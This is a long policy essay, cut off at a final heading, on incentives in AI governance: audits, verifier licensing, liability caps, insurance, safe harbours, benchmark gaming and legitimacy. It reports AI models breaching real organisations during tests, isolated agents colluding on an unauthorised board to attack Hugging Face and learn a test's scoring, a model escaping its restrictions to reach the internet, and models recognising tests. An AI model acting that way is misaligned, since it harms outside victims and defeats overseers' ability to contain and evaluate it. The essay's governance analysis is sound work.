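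The audit's usefulness is limited because each developer writes its own safety framework. The auditor checks whether the developer has followed that framework and met the law's other requirements. Stephen Clare, a lead writer of the International AI Safety Report, said in February that these frameworks differ in the risks they cover and the practices they recommend, according to the transcript in Digital Watch's *Who Watches the Watchers Building Trust in AI Governance* (2026). A developer with a modest framework could therefore pass more easily than one with an ambitious framework.

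State officials may not see the most important findings either. The developer decides what to redact from the report to protect trade secrets or security, and DLA Piper points out that no state body has an explicit right to the unredacted version. Nuclear inspectors also kept their reports from the public, but they could take a bad report to the regulator.

SB 315 forbids developers to make an auditor's fee depend on the result, and SB 813 forbids designated verifiers to accept such terms. This is sensible, but an auditor still has a reason to write a favorable report if it knows it would lose next year's contract after an unfavorable one. The important changes in Gujarat for this problem were the assigned auditor and the central pool. Neither state has adopted them, and neither sends a second team to repeat part of the audit. Illinois could add all three without changing what its auditors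 look for.

Further laws may follow. According to DLA Piper, a bipartisan draft in Congress would require large developers to hire verifiers licensed and supervised by the federal government, and Virginia has ordered a study of the idea. CIO Dive reports that OpenAI wrote in a blog post that it would prefer a federal requirement but considered California's laws a step in the right direction. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a campaign group, expects more audits to become compulsory once there are recognised auditors to do them.

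### A private test that reached real companies

Irregular, a private security company, tests how well AI models can attack computer networks. The three break-ins by Anthropic's models happened during tests that Anthropic ran with Irregular. The models were supposed to attack only practice targets.

Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reports that the tests had been set up wrongly. One model uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public library of software for the Python programming language, and the package ran on 15 systems. The incidents dated back to April, but Anthropic did not disclose them until 30 July.

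This mistake shows that testers can cause the harm they are looking for, and that the victims may be people who never agreed to take part. A government laboratory could have made the same mistake, so it isn't an argument against private testing in particular. But a licence should cover how a verifier contains a model as well as how it measures one. SB 813 partly provides for this by requiring the state to consider cybersecurity lapses when it decides whether to suspend a verifier. Regular inspections of test sites would be better, because a verifier may not notice its own lapse, and has a reason to keep quiet if it does.

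### Outsiders investigate OpenAI

Two other private evaluators published reports on the Hugging Face attack on 26 August, about six weeks after it happened. They were METR and Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to control untrustworthy models. OpenAI released its own account the same day.

In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), METR reported that about 1,200 agents meant to be isolated from each other had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR judged that they were mainly trying to understand the test's scoring system rather than steal the answers.

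This was far more than the public could have learned from a press release, and other developers could use it to check whether their own agents had a way to communicate. It also came quickly. In November the European Commission, with its new legal powers, was still asking OpenAI and Anthropic basic questions about their incidents.

But OpenAI held the records, and neither METR nor Redwood could have forced it to share them or to fix the problems they found. Less than a month after the reports, another OpenAI model got around its restrictions and reached the internet.

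A licensing law could make such investigations routine. After a serious incident, an agency could appoint a licensed verifier, pay it from a common fund and require the developer to open its records. Illinois's SB 315 provides part of what this would need by requiring developers to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, but it defines those incidents narrowly. Apart from certain cases in which a model deceives its developer, the definition mostly requires death, injury or very large losses, so a break-in like the one at Hugging Face might not count.

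## When do liability limits, insurance and public rescue make developers less careful?

Under liability rules, a company that expects to pay for the harm it causes has a reason to prevent it, even if no inspector ever visits. That reason gets weaker if the company can't pay, if the law limits what it owes, or if someone else has promised to pay instead.

### A precaution worth buying

In economists' simple model of the problem, a developer spends *x* on precautions, the probability of a disaster is then *p(x)*, and the disaster would do harm *H*. The best level of spending for society minimises *x + p(x)H*, the cost of precautions plus the expected harm. A developer that can lose at most *W* instead minimises *x + p(x)min(H, W)*, where *min(H, W)* is the smaller of *H* and *W*. The two sums differ only when *H* is greater than *W*, because the developer then ignores the part of the harm it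 would never have to pay for.

Suppose a disaster would do $1,000 billion of harm, and a containment system costing $0.5 billion would cut its probability from 0.2% to 0.1%. The expected harm (the probability times the harm) falls from $2 billion to $1 billion, so the system saves society more than it costs. But a company that can lose at most $100 billion sees its own expected loss fall by only $0.1 billion, from $0.2 billion to $0.1 billion, so it doesn't buy the system. If a legislature then caps the company's liability at $10 billion, the system is worth even less to it.

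| Who is deciding | The most they can lose | What halving the risk is worth to them |
|---|---|---|
| Society | $1,000 billion | $1 billion |
| A company with no cap | $100 billion | $100 million |
| The same company with a cap | $10 billion | $10 million |

The company rejects this system with or without the cap, but the cap can change its decision about cheaper precautions. If a measure with the same effect cost $50 million, the company would buy it only if its liability were uncapped, even though society would save $20 for every dollar spent. A cap of $200 billion would make no difference, because the company couldn't pay that much.

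The model leaves out future profits, which a company also loses if it goes bankrupt. Mary Evans and Scott Gilpatric found that a company that mainly fears a ruinous lawsuit may take more care than its assets alone would suggest, while one that mainly fears running out of money takes less. Trout (2025), who discusses their work in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, thinks many AI start-ups are in the second position because they lose money quickly and could fall behind their rivals long before any catastrophe.

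The model also assumes that a company has to pay for any disaster it causes. American tort law already requires developers to take reasonable care, according to *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024). In one of the paper's hypothetical cases, an AI model writes a computer worm during a test, and the worm escapes and damages millions of machines. But victims have to show that the developer's carelessness caused their loss, and they may never learn that AI was involved. Courts may excuse a developer if nobody could have foreseen the misuse, and judges sometimes limit very large awards. If the $100 billion company thinks it has an even chance of having to pay, halving the risk is worth $50 million to it instead of $100 million.

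### Could the developers pay?

Trout asks whether frontier developers could survive a bill of $20 billion, which is roughly the most that insurers would cover for a single company. In mid-2025, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon clearly could have, since each had net assets in the hundreds of billions. Smaller developers such as Mistral and Cohere probably couldn't have. OpenAI and Anthropic would have had to raise the money from investors just after causing a disaster.

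Friedman (2025), in *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, considers larger disasters. Hurricane Katrina did about $125 billion of damage, and one estimate puts the cost of the coronavirus pandemic to the United States at $16 trillion. No company could pay for another pandemic. Trout concludes that being judgment-proof is not the main problem for the largest developers, while Friedman treats it as one of the three main reasons developers underinvest in safety. They disagree mostly because they are discussing disasters of different sizes. Friedman's figures are the relevant ones for the disasters that worry AI safety researchers most.

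Companies in other industries seem to take less care when they can avoid paying for the damage they cause. Trout cites a study by the economist Judson Boomhower of a Texas insurance requirement that made it harder for oil and gas producers to avoid clean-up costs by going bankrupt. After Texas introduced the requirement, the environmental record of small producers improved substantially.

### When a promise changes behaviour

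A company is judgment-proof when it could never pay for a disaster it caused, which gives it too little reason to take precautions. Friedman treats this as the same problem as moral hazard, but moral hazard requires a promise to limit or cover the company's losses. The test is whether the company takes less care after the promise than it did before. The remedies also differ, because a government can withdraw a promise but can't give a judgment-proof company enough money to pay for a disaster.

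A government promise to rescue a company's owners is a greater threat to safety than a promise to compensate its victims. Suppose the government promises to compensate victims for everything beyond the $100 billion that the company can pay. The company still loses its $100 billion, so its incentives don't change. Now suppose the government instead promises to keep the company in business after a disaster, leaving shareholders with $90 billion of their $100 billion. They can lose only $10 billion, so they will treat precautions much as they would under the $10 billion cap.

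Insurance can make developers more or less careful. If a policy covers the whole loss and every company pays the same premium, a company saves no money by taking precautions. Insurers can restore the incentive by charging safer companies less. Haitao Yin, Howard Kunreuther and Matthew White tested this in a 2011 study of underground fuel tanks. One American state ended a public programme that paid to clean up leaks, so tank owners had to turn to private insurers, who charged more for tanks that were likely to leak. The number of leaks fell by more than 20%, because owners closed or replaced the worst tanks.

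### How America insures its nuclear plants

The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 limits what the nuclear industry has to pay the public after an accident. Congress wanted private companies to build reactors, and the cap helped to persuade them, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*. The Act now works in layers:

1. The owner of each plant buys $500 million of liability insurance for the site. American Nuclear Insurers, which specialises in this business, provides the cover.
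2. If the damage exceeds $500 million, the owners of all the country's large reactors share the excess equally, up to about $158 million per reactor. With 95 reactors, this layer provides $15.0 billion, which brings the total to $15.5 billion, according to the Congressional Research Service (2025). A possible 5% surcharge raises the maximum to $165.9 million per reactor and the total to about $16.3 billion.
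3. Beyond that, the industry owes nothing more. Congress has promised to consider what else to do for the victims, which could mean using public money.

The owners pay into the second layer only after an accident, and the American Nuclear Society notes that they can do so in annual instalments.

If a reactor accident did $100 billion of damage, the owner of the failed reactor would owe about $166 million, the same as the owner of each of the other 94 reactors. Victims would depend on Congress for the remaining $84 billion or so. EBSCO reports that critics call this a subsidy to the nuclear industry, and in one sense it clearly is, because the industry doesn't pay for the risk above the cap.

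It is less clear that the cap makes plants more dangerous. The owner of a ruined reactor loses the reactor and its future revenue, and federal regulators might close its other plants. American power companies also often hold reactors through separate subsidiaries. A subsidiary whose main asset was one reactor would go bankrupt long before paying $16 billion, so the Act probably provides more money for victims than ordinary liability would. The best argument for a liability limit is that, in return for the cap, the industry guarantees a large sum that a single company might not have.

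The effect of the insurance itself is also in dispute. The second layer charges every reactor the same, so it doesn't reward a careful owner. But in the first layer, according to Trout, American Nuclear Insurers employs nuclear engineers to inspect plants and adjusts its premiums to what they find. The industry also has a mutual, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, which is an insurer owned by its customers. It sells policies only to plants that belong to INPO, the industry's inspection body, and INPO's inspections affect the price.

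Trout (2026), in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, gives insurers much of the credit for a fall of more than 90% in critical safety incidents at American nuclear plants. He adds that insurers in the 1970s expected a serious incident about once in every 400 years of operating a reactor, which turned out to be roughly right, while a government report estimated once in 20,000 years. The insurers' estimate is impressive, but it is harder to tell how much they reduced incidents, because INPO and the federal regulator were pressing for safety over the same period. American Nuclear Insurers was also covering Three Mile Island when it melted down. Trout works for a company that insures AI, so he isn't neutral, although he did the research before he joined.

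### Would insurers make AI developers safer?

Insurance always creates some moral hazard, so Trout asks when insurers reduce risk enough to outweigh it. He argues that companies must already be taking too little care, because insurers can't improve on incentives that are already right. Insurers must also have both a reason to reduce the risk and the means to do it. The table compares his main conditions with frontier AI.

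| Condition | Does frontier AI meet it? |
|---|---|
| Companies take too little care without insurance | Yes, for catastrophes that mainly hurt outsiders |
| The insurer has a few large customers, which it can afford to study closely | Yes |
| The insurer would lose a lot in a catastrophe | No, because existing policies have low limits and exclude many catastrophes |
| The insurer is a specialist or a mutual | Not yet, for catastrophic risks |
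| The law is clear about who must pay | No |
| The insurer can tell a careful customer from a careless one | Only partly, because the technology changes so quickly |

The third condition is the hardest to meet. Insurers told Trout they might offer a few hundred million dollars of cover against AI catastrophes, for a yearly premium of 6–10% of the amount covered. He expects developers would struggle to find cover above about $500 million. The largest technology companies can also insure themselves through captives, insurance companies that they own. A captive has little power over its parent and adds no independent check.

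Trout therefore wants the government to make a few leading developers buy at least $2 billion of cover for named catastrophes and to forbid them to use captives. He hopes they would respond by forming a mutual, which could borrow engineers from its members, pay for safety research that helps all of them and charge careless members more. If they didn't form one, the government could make insurers offer the cover jointly.

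A $2 billion policy, however, gives the insurer only a small stake in a $1,000 billion disaster. Halving the risk from 0.2% to 0.1% would save it $2 million in expected claims, so it has no financial reason to insist on the $0.5 billion containment system. Like the developer, the insurer can lose only a limited amount. It would have a stronger reason to prevent accidents that cost a few billion dollars, and Trout expects precautions against those to reduce the risk of worse ones too. That seems plausible for better security against hackers, but less so for expensive precautions against dangers that don't show up in smaller accidents.

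The legal scholars Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff doubt that insurers will price AI cover in a way that encourages safety. They point to cyber insurance. After some attacks, insurers have supplied lawyers who stopped investigators from sharing their findings with the victim company, in case the findings became evidence of negligence. The company was then less likely to lose a lawsuit but also less likely to fix the problem. Trout accepts that this happens and recommends disclosure rules and clearer liability to prevent it.

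He also argues that crude prices would still help, because developers would pay more as they deployed their models more widely. That might slow the industry as a whole, but two developers of the same size would pay the same premium even if one were far more careful. To encourage care, insurers would have to refuse cover to developers without specific safeguards, as some cyber insurers already do.

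### OpenAI and the federal backstop

In November 2025 OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, said at a *Wall Street Journal* event that the company hoped for a federal "backstop" to help finance its computing infrastructure. A government guarantee would let OpenAI borrow more cheaply, because taxpayers would repay its lenders if it failed. Friar withdrew the remark within hours and said OpenAI was not seeking a backstop. David Sacks, the White House's adviser on AI, replied the next day that there would be no federal bailout for AI. He said the country had at least five major frontier developers, and if one failed, others would take its place. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed that taxpayers shouldn't rescue companies that make bad business decisions.

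The dispute was about debt rather than compensation for a disaster. A loan guarantee would still have weakened an important check on the company, because lenders who could lose their own money have a reason to ask what could go wrong. Altman also said in an interview released that week that he expected the government to become AI's insurer of last resort because the industry's economic effects would be so large.

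Sacks's reply is convincing if only one developer fails, but a disaster could frighten customers and lenders away from all of them at once. The government would then have to either rescue an industry it considers vital to national security or lose it. Trout argues that governments can't credibly promise to refuse a rescue in such cases. In September 2008 the American government let the investment bank Lehman Brothers fail, then rescued the insurer AIG the next day. Lenders would have even more reason to expect a rescue if the government owned shares in a developer.

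A disaster might also make the public so angry that politicians punished the industry instead of rescuing it, and Trout notes that a company can't fully expect both. He found that public charity towards the companies responsible for the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill was quite limited, although they relied on the government's emergency services. We therefore shouldn't assume that developers already count on a rescue, and a few public remarks are weak evidence that any of them is less careful because it expects one.

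### Two bills that pull in opposite directions

SB 3444, a bill introduced in Illinois, would shield developers from liability for a "critical harm" if they hadn't caused it intentionally or recklessly and had published their safety protocol and transparency reports. Critical harms include the death or serious injury of at least 100 people and property damage of at least $1 billion. OpenAI supported the bill in spring 2026, saying it focused on reducing serious harm while letting people and businesses use the technology. Anthropic opposed it.

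SB 3444 would remove a qualifying developer's liability for damage above a set threshold unless the developer was reckless. Lawsuits over such damage would therefore give it no reason to do more than avoid recklessness. Victims could sue a merely careless developer over $900 million of property damage but not over $2 billion. Nuclear operators also got a limit on their liability, but in return they had to guarantee about $16 billion for victims. SB 3444 would instead require developers to publish documents.

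Supporters of liability limits have some reasonable arguments. The threat of being sued over a trillion-dollar disaster is only a weak incentive for a developer that couldn't pay for one, so a limit removes less incentive than it seems to. Developers also receive only part of the benefit of their work. If a model helps researchers find a new drug, patients may gain far more than the developer earns, and unlimited liability could lead the developer to withhold the model. But a government could pay developers for such work without removing a reason to prevent catastrophes. Trout would accept a high enough limit because he expects extra potential losses to have little effect on safety spending beyond some point. Nobody knows where that point is for AI, but it is unlikely to be zero.

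The Future of Life Institute, a campaign group concerned with extreme risks, proposes nearly the opposite in *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026). Its model bill, published in July, would impose strict liability, which means a developer would have to pay for a catastrophe caused by its model even if the developer had been careful. The bill defines a catastrophe as at least 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries, $1 billion of property damage or a significant disruption of critical infrastructure. It covers only general-purpose models that took more than 10²⁶ calculations to train and are powerful enough to cause such harm.

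If several frontier developers contributed to the model, victims could collect the full amount from any of them. A developer that let anyone download a model's weights would remain liable for five years for foreseeable catastrophes, including those caused by modified versions. Developers also couldn't use contracts to make their customers pay the damages.

The institute mainly argues that victims can't prove negligence when the evidence is inside the developer's laboratory. This is a serious problem, and strict liability would solve much of it. But if a company can't pay in full for the harm it causes, strict liability can give it a weaker incentive to be careful than a well-enforced negligence rule. In the earlier example, the company can lose $100 billion and has an expected liability of $200 million. If courts would consider it negligent not to install a particular safeguard that halves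 the risk, the company would spend up to $200 million on it under a negligence rule, because a careful company owes nothing. Under strict liability, it would spend up to $100 million, because it would still have to pay if the disaster happened, so the safeguard would remove only half its expected liability.

This advantage disappears if courts can't work out which safeguards a careful developer would have used, which is likely while the technology is so new. Strict liability therefore looks better for AI for now. It makes claims easier to win, but it doesn't give the company any more money to pay them.

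### Making rivals share the bill

Friedman proposes that if a company caused a catastrophe and couldn't cover the damages, the other frontier developers would have to pay the rest. Riskier companies would pay a larger share, under a formula based on factors such as computing power and AI revenue. Friedman hopes developers would then watch each other, share safety tools and agree on outside audits.

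Suppose five developers would each lose $100 billion in the $1,000 billion disaster, so that victims would receive $500 billion instead of $100 billion. The containment system would then be worth $100 million to each developer, or $500 million in total, which is what it costs. But the developer that needs it would gain only $100 million, so the other four would have to contribute, and each would prefer to let the others pay.

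To avoid moral hazard, Friedman would make the responsible company use up everything it has before its rivals pay anything. Its incentive to be careful would then be no weaker than it is today. He is less sure that the company should always have to fail first, because its collapse might interrupt valuable safety research or let a less careful company buy its technology. Allowing exceptions would bring back part of the moral hazard, and every developer in trouble would claim to deserve one.

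Nuclear power provides a partial test of the idea. Trout points out that Congress made reactor owners share each other's losses in 1975, yet they formed no effective body to police each other until after Three Mile Island in 1979. They owed nothing until an accident happened, so the potential cost of another owner's carelessness was easy to ignore. AI developers might react faster because their shares of the losses could be far larger.

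With those larger shares, a single disaster in the example would bankrupt all five developers at once, leaving no competitor to take their place. The government would be under enormous pressure to rescue them, and if they expected a rescue, they would have less reason to watch each other. It would be safer to make developers pay into a common fund every year, with higher payments from the riskier ones. Some money would then be set aside before a disaster, and a careless developer would pay more even in years when nothing went wrong.

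## Does official approval make developers less careful?

Official approval, or someone else's safety work, can make a developer less careful even if nobody has promised it money. A company that gets legal protection for meeting a minimum standard may do only the minimum. A company that knows what a test contains may work on passing it instead of on being safe. Companies may stop paying for research once the government pays for it. When a new method makes models safer, companies may respond with riskier releases.

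### Doing the minimum

A safe harbour protects a firm from some lawsuits as long as it follows an approved standard. Suppose a developer already meets the standard and is considering a further precaution, which costs $20 million and would cut its expected legal bills by $50 million. The developer would take the precaution if there were no safe harbour, but under one it no longer faces those lawsuits, so the precaution saves it nothing.

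The same safe harbour can make a careless company more careful. If meeting the standard costs $10 million and the protection is worth $15 million, a company that would otherwise have done nothing will comply. A safe harbour therefore moves companies towards the standard from above and below, and the public gains only if enough of them started below it.

Ball wants private bodies to certify a "heightened standard of care", so fewer developers would exceed the standard. Keeping it high would be difficult. He estimates that algorithmic efficiency improves by around 400% a year, and expects a capability that is expensive today to cost about a tenth as much within twelve months. Many more people could then misuse it. A safeguard that was adequate last year may no longer be, but a protected developer has little legal reason to replace it until somebody updates the standard. No frontier developer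 has yet worked under a safe harbour like Ball's, so this is a prediction based on incentives.

One remedy is to keep developers liable even when they comply with the rules. American courts usually treat compliance with a safety regulation as evidence, but not proof, of reasonable care, and California's SB 813 takes a similar approach to audits. If compliance halved the expected legal bills in the example, the extra precaution would still save the developer $25 million, so the developer would still pay for it.

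A weaker reward attracts fewer companies to a voluntary standard, but a government can make the standard compulsory and leave liability in place to encourage companies to go beyond it. For disasters too large for a developer to pay for, the standard itself has to be demanding.

### Working for the test

Suppose there are 1,000 ways to phrase a request for help with a weapon, and a model answers 400 of them. A regulator tests the model with a published list of 100 phrasings, and it answers 40. The developer then blocks only those 40. The model now passes the test perfectly, although it still answers 360 of the 1,000. If the regulator tested it with a new random sample of 100, it would answer about 36.

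Volkswagen similarly programmed its diesel cars to recognise the standard laboratory test and reduce emissions fully only while the test was running. On the road, some cars emitted up to 40 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides. Researchers at West Virginia University discovered the difference by driving the cars on ordinary roads with portable instruments, and in 2015 the company admitted that about 11 million vehicles had the software.

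A developer may not need to cheat if the test measures the wrong thing. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) examined whether common safety benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) measure anything separate from general ability. They combined the results of 12 ability tests, covering subjects such as mathematics and medicine, into one capability score for each of 26 chat models. They then compared the models' ranking on that score with their ranking on each safety benchmark. A correlation of 100% means the two rankings are identical, and a negative correlation means more capable models tended to rank lower on safety.

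| Benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | The model recognises everyday moral norms | 82% |
| TruthfulQA | It avoids common misconceptions | 81% |
| Chatbot Arena | People prefer its answers | 62% |
| Human-written jailbreaks | It resists attempts to get around its safeguards | −31% |
| Sycophancy | It doesn't just repeat the user's opinion | −67% |
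| WMDP, biosecurity | It lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −88% |

About half of the safety benchmarks closely tracked general capability. A regulator that required a high TruthfulQA score would mostly be requiring a more capable model, and a developer could comply by training a bigger one. The biosecurity benchmark is harder to satisfy this way, because more capable models have more dangerous knowledge unless the developer limits it.

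A model that repeats fewer misconceptions is better for its users, whatever the reason, but the score can't show whether the developer did any safety work. Ren and colleagues found a 77% correlation between capability and one version of a bias benchmark. Google DeepMind reported that version as a measure of safety, although the benchmark's creators had included it only for comparison. Ren and colleagues also say that companies present ordinary progress as safety more often under regulatory scrutiny, but they didn't test this. The models they tested date from 2024 or earlier, so the exact correlations may no longer hold.

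Meta gave a clearer example of tuning a model to a test in April 2025. Its new Llama 4 Maverick model reached second place on Chatbot Arena, where users vote for the better of two anonymous answers. But Meta had entered an experimental version tuned for conversation, and the version it released to the public ranked far lower when the site tested it. Meta was competing only for prestige, and a developer would have much more to gain from doing well on a test that decided whether it could sell its model.

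Government testing has had better results so far. For example, it led OpenAI to repair ChatGPT Agent. Government testers invent new attacks, so a developer can't prepare by blocking a fixed list of requests. But those tests were voluntary, and companies may be less open with a tester who can stop a launch.

Unannounced tests would help. A regulator could change its questions each time and test released models through ordinary customer accounts, so that the developer couldn't supply a special version. Surprise tests of a model without safeguards would be harder, because the developer has to hand that version over, but the regulator could still keep the questions secret.

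The model may also recognise a test. In September 2025 Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 sometimes wrote that it suspected it was being tested. If a model behaves better when it suspects a test, even a test its developer didn't expect can give a misleading result. METR found that OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how a test was scored, so testers may have to keep the answers from the model as well as from the company. Regulators will therefore need to check how models behave in real use, much as the researchers did with Volkswagen's cars.

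### Does public research replace private research?

If a public institute pays for a study that a developer would have paid for anyway, the developer can spend its money on something else, and no extra safety research gets done. Economists call this crowding out.

*Is Public R&D a Complement or Substitute for Private R&D?* (David, Hall and Toole, 1999) compared 33 sets of results on research and development (R&D) in general. Eleven found that public money replaced private money on balance. These came from 9 of the 19 studies of firms or smaller units, but only 2 of the 14 studies of whole industries or countries. The review calls the evidence ambivalent and doesn't try to reach a single verdict.

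Part of this difference may only reflect higher wages. Suppose a country has 1,000 AI safety researchers, who cost $300 million a year, and the government adds $30 million. Training more researchers takes years, so at first the same 1,000 people may earn 10% more. Total spending rises, and companies may spend more to keep their staff, but nobody does any extra research. David and colleagues cite evidence from the economist Austan Goolsbee that American public research money raised scientists' wages. Economy-wide figures can therefore make public money look more helpful than it is.

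Later research is more favourable to public funding. Fornaro (2026), in *The impact of R&D policies*, reviews about 20 years of studies and concludes that subsidies and tax credits generally lead companies to spend more on research. The effects on innovation and productivity are less certain and can take a long time to appear. In a 2014 review that Fornaro summarises, about 60% of studies found that public support increased private spending. Another, from 2016, combined 52 studies and corrected for journals' tendency to publish striking results. It rejected the idea that public money displaces private spending, but found that companies' response was weak. Business Finland, a government agency that gives companies research grants and so had an interest in the answer, funded Fornaro's review.

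Most of these studies concern money given to companies. Britain's alignment grants go largely to outside researchers, so evidence on universities and public institutes is more relevant. One American study that David and colleagues discuss found that a 10% increase in the stock of public basic medical research led drug companies to do about 5% more research of their own, but only after six to eight years. In that time, AI developers may replace their models many times.

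*The Effect of Public Science on Corporate R&D* (Arora, Belenzon and colleagues, 2023) is less optimistic. It found that inventions from universities and public institutes reduced companies' demand for their own research, perhaps because start-ups used the inventions to compete with those companies. Companies did benefit from hiring university-trained people.

For AI safety, this is a reason to choose grants carefully. Public money can't crowd out a study that no company would fund, but it can easily replace company spending on work that makes a product more reliable. Training new researchers also helps with the wage problem because it increases the supply. Free government testing could still tempt a developer to cut its own tests. An agency can reduce that risk by refusing to start testing until the developer has submitted its own results.

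### Safer models, more releases

Suppose each deployment of a model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing $1 billion of harm. Ten deployments then have an expected harm of $10 million. If a new safety method halves the risk to 1 in 2,000, and the developer responds by deploying the model 30 times instead of 10, the expected harm rises by half, to $15 million.

With 20 deployments, the extra use would cancel the improvement, and with 15, the expected harm would fall to $7.5 million. In general, halving the risk reduces expected harm as long as deployments less than double. A method that removed 90% of the risk would reduce expected harm to $3 million even with 30 deployments.

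The effect also depends on what the extra deployments replace. If 20 of the 30 replaced a rival's models that still carried the old risk, total expected harm would fall from $30 million to $15 million. But a developer might use the new method to enter hospitals or power stations, where each failure would do more damage.

Economists call this response risk compensation, and the best-known research on it concerns cars. In 1966 the United States introduced rules requiring seat belts and other safety devices. Peltzman (1975), in *Regulation of Automobile Safety*, argued that drivers responded by taking more risks. In an interview, *Sam Peltzman Thinks You Should Belt Up*, he explains that he compared the actual death rate with an estimate of what it would have been without the rules, and found no benefit. There were more accidents, but each tended to be less harmful, so about as many drivers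 were killed.

Others soon disputed the size of the effect. *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour* (Crandall and Graham, 1984) found some extra risk-taking, but the benefits of the safety devices were much larger. *A Note On Peltzman's Theory Of Offsetting Consumer Behavior* (Garbacz, 1985) ran Peltzman's model on richer data and found little or no extra risk-taking. Most tests up to the early 2000s found some, according to Winston, Maheshri and Mannering (2006), but those tests relied on aggregate data, which can hide what individual drivers do.

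Cohen and Einav (2003), in *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior*, found no significant evidence that seat belts encourage careless driving. A seat belt can't protect a pedestrian, so if belts made drivers reckless, more pedestrians and cyclists should die as more drivers wore them. Cohen and Einav looked for this in every American state between 1983 and 1997. People are more likely to wear a belt when driving is dangerous, which can make belts look harmful, so they used the changes in belt use that followed new seat belt laws. Deaths among people in cars fell, while deaths among people outside them didn't change significantly.

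They also estimated that raising belt use from 68% to 90% would save about 1,500 to 3,000 lives a year. That would be worthwhile, but it is far below the government's estimate of 5,536.

Anderson, Liang and Sabia (2022), in *Mandatory Seatbelt Laws and Traffic Fatalities*, reproduced these results on the laws and extended the data to 2019. Laws that let police stop a driver just for not wearing a belt reduced deaths among people in cars by 5–9%, and the main results again showed no effect on deaths outside them. But when they weighted states by population, three of four versions of the analysis linked stricter enforcement to more deaths outside the car. Risk compensation among ordinary drivers therefore seems small, but the evidence doesn't rule it out.

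AI developers may resemble racing drivers, who can use extra safety to drive faster and win. *Estimating the Offsetting Effects of Driver Behavior in Response to Safety Regulation* found that Formula One drivers drove more recklessly as their cars became safer. On average, the safety changes between 1963 and 1973 left the number of driver casualties unchanged.

The comparison isn't perfect, because a racing driver risks his own life, while a developer mostly risks other people's. A developer that never let danger to outsiders hold it back would have released the model anyway, so risk compensation doesn't apply to it. Risk compensation is more likely when a developer, a customer or a regulator was holding back a release because of the danger.

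Developers' safety policies deliberately allow for this by letting a company release a more capable model once it has stronger safeguards. This is reasonable if the safeguards work as well as the company thinks. But if everyone believes a method halves the risk when it removes only a tenth of it, tripling the number of deployments raises the expected harm in the example from $10 million to $27 million. A regulator that approves a safety method should therefore also track how many deployments follow and where.

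### When a regulator judges research it paid for

Public bodies can become less careful too. Suppose a public institute pays for and helps design a new way to monitor AI agents, and a minister praises it. A developer adopts the method and asks the same institute for permission to release a model. If the institute finds that the monitoring doesn't work, it has to admit that its own project failed, and the developer can reply that it did what the institute recommended.

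This conflict is still mostly hypothetical in AI, because neither the British institute nor the American agency that helped Anthropic build its nuclear filter can block a release. It would become serious if a government gave either body a veto without changing its other work.

A case from cryptography shows the danger of relying on official approval. In 2006 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which now houses the American AI testing centre, endorsed a method for generating random numbers that the National Security Agency (NSA) had helped to design. The following year, two Microsoft researchers showed that its designers could have built in a secret way to predict the numbers. NIST didn't advise people to stop using the method until September 2013, after leaked documents had drawn attention to the NSA's role. A panel of outside experts later told NIST to build its own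 expertise so that it wouldn't have to defer to the NSA.

Having one body fund research and another license models is the obvious remedy, but a licensing body that did no research might have to rely on the companies' explanations. People who have built a safety method often know best where it fails. The 1974 law that split up the US Atomic Energy Commission gave the new nuclear regulator its own research office to check safety claims, and another agency took over reactor development. An AI licensing body could likewise have its own testers and a budget for trying to break the methods that others had funded.

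Two bodies need two sets of experts, which a small country might struggle to find. A cheaper safeguard is to bar anyone who funded or designed a method from judging it, and to pay outsiders to attack it. When the institute endorses a method, it could also announce which test results would make it withdraw the endorsement. Its officials would find it easier to admit a failure because they would be following a rule they had published in advance.

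## What would give anyone the right to decide?

A licensing body that kept its testers separate from its grant-makers would probably judge models more reliably. But judging reliably is different from having the right to impose those judgements on other people. A decision about a dangerous model affects people who have never heard of the model or of the body that approved it.

Suppose a developer has trained a model that could bring new cancer drugs to patients a year earlier, but that also makes it much easier for criminals to break into hospital computers. Someone has to choose between releasing it now and holding it back until hospitals have repaired their systems. An elected government, the developer, a network of independent experts and an international agency might each claim the right to make that choice, although no international agency has that power over AI today.

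### Belief and right

The sociologist Max Weber treated legitimacy purely as a belief. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010), he thought people accept authority because it has existed for a long time, because they have faith in the person in charge, or because they trust that officials follow lawful rules. A developer with an admired chief executive might have legitimacy based on faith in that person, and would find recruits and legislators easier to persuade.

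People can hold such beliefs for poor reasons, though. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (Abiri, 2026) describes research in China by Fu, Xu and Zhang. People were more likely to see a policy as legitimate when it was put in legal form, even when the policy was online censorship and the law offered no guarantee of rights and no independent courts. Signs of fair treatment, such as a chance to be heard, had a larger effect. A developer might likewise win public trust with an impressive rulebook, even if nobody had given it the right to write one.

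In *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions*, Buchanan and Keohane (2006) say an institution has the right to rule if it is morally justified in making rules and other people have a reason, whether or not they like a particular rule, to comply or at least not to interfere. If a legitimate agency ordered a three-month delay, the developer would have a reason to wait even if its own scientists thought the delay was a mistake. Buchanan and Keohane set this bar lower than justice because people disagree about what justice requires, and if they supported only perfectly just institutions, they would have none to help make the world more just.

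### Five tests

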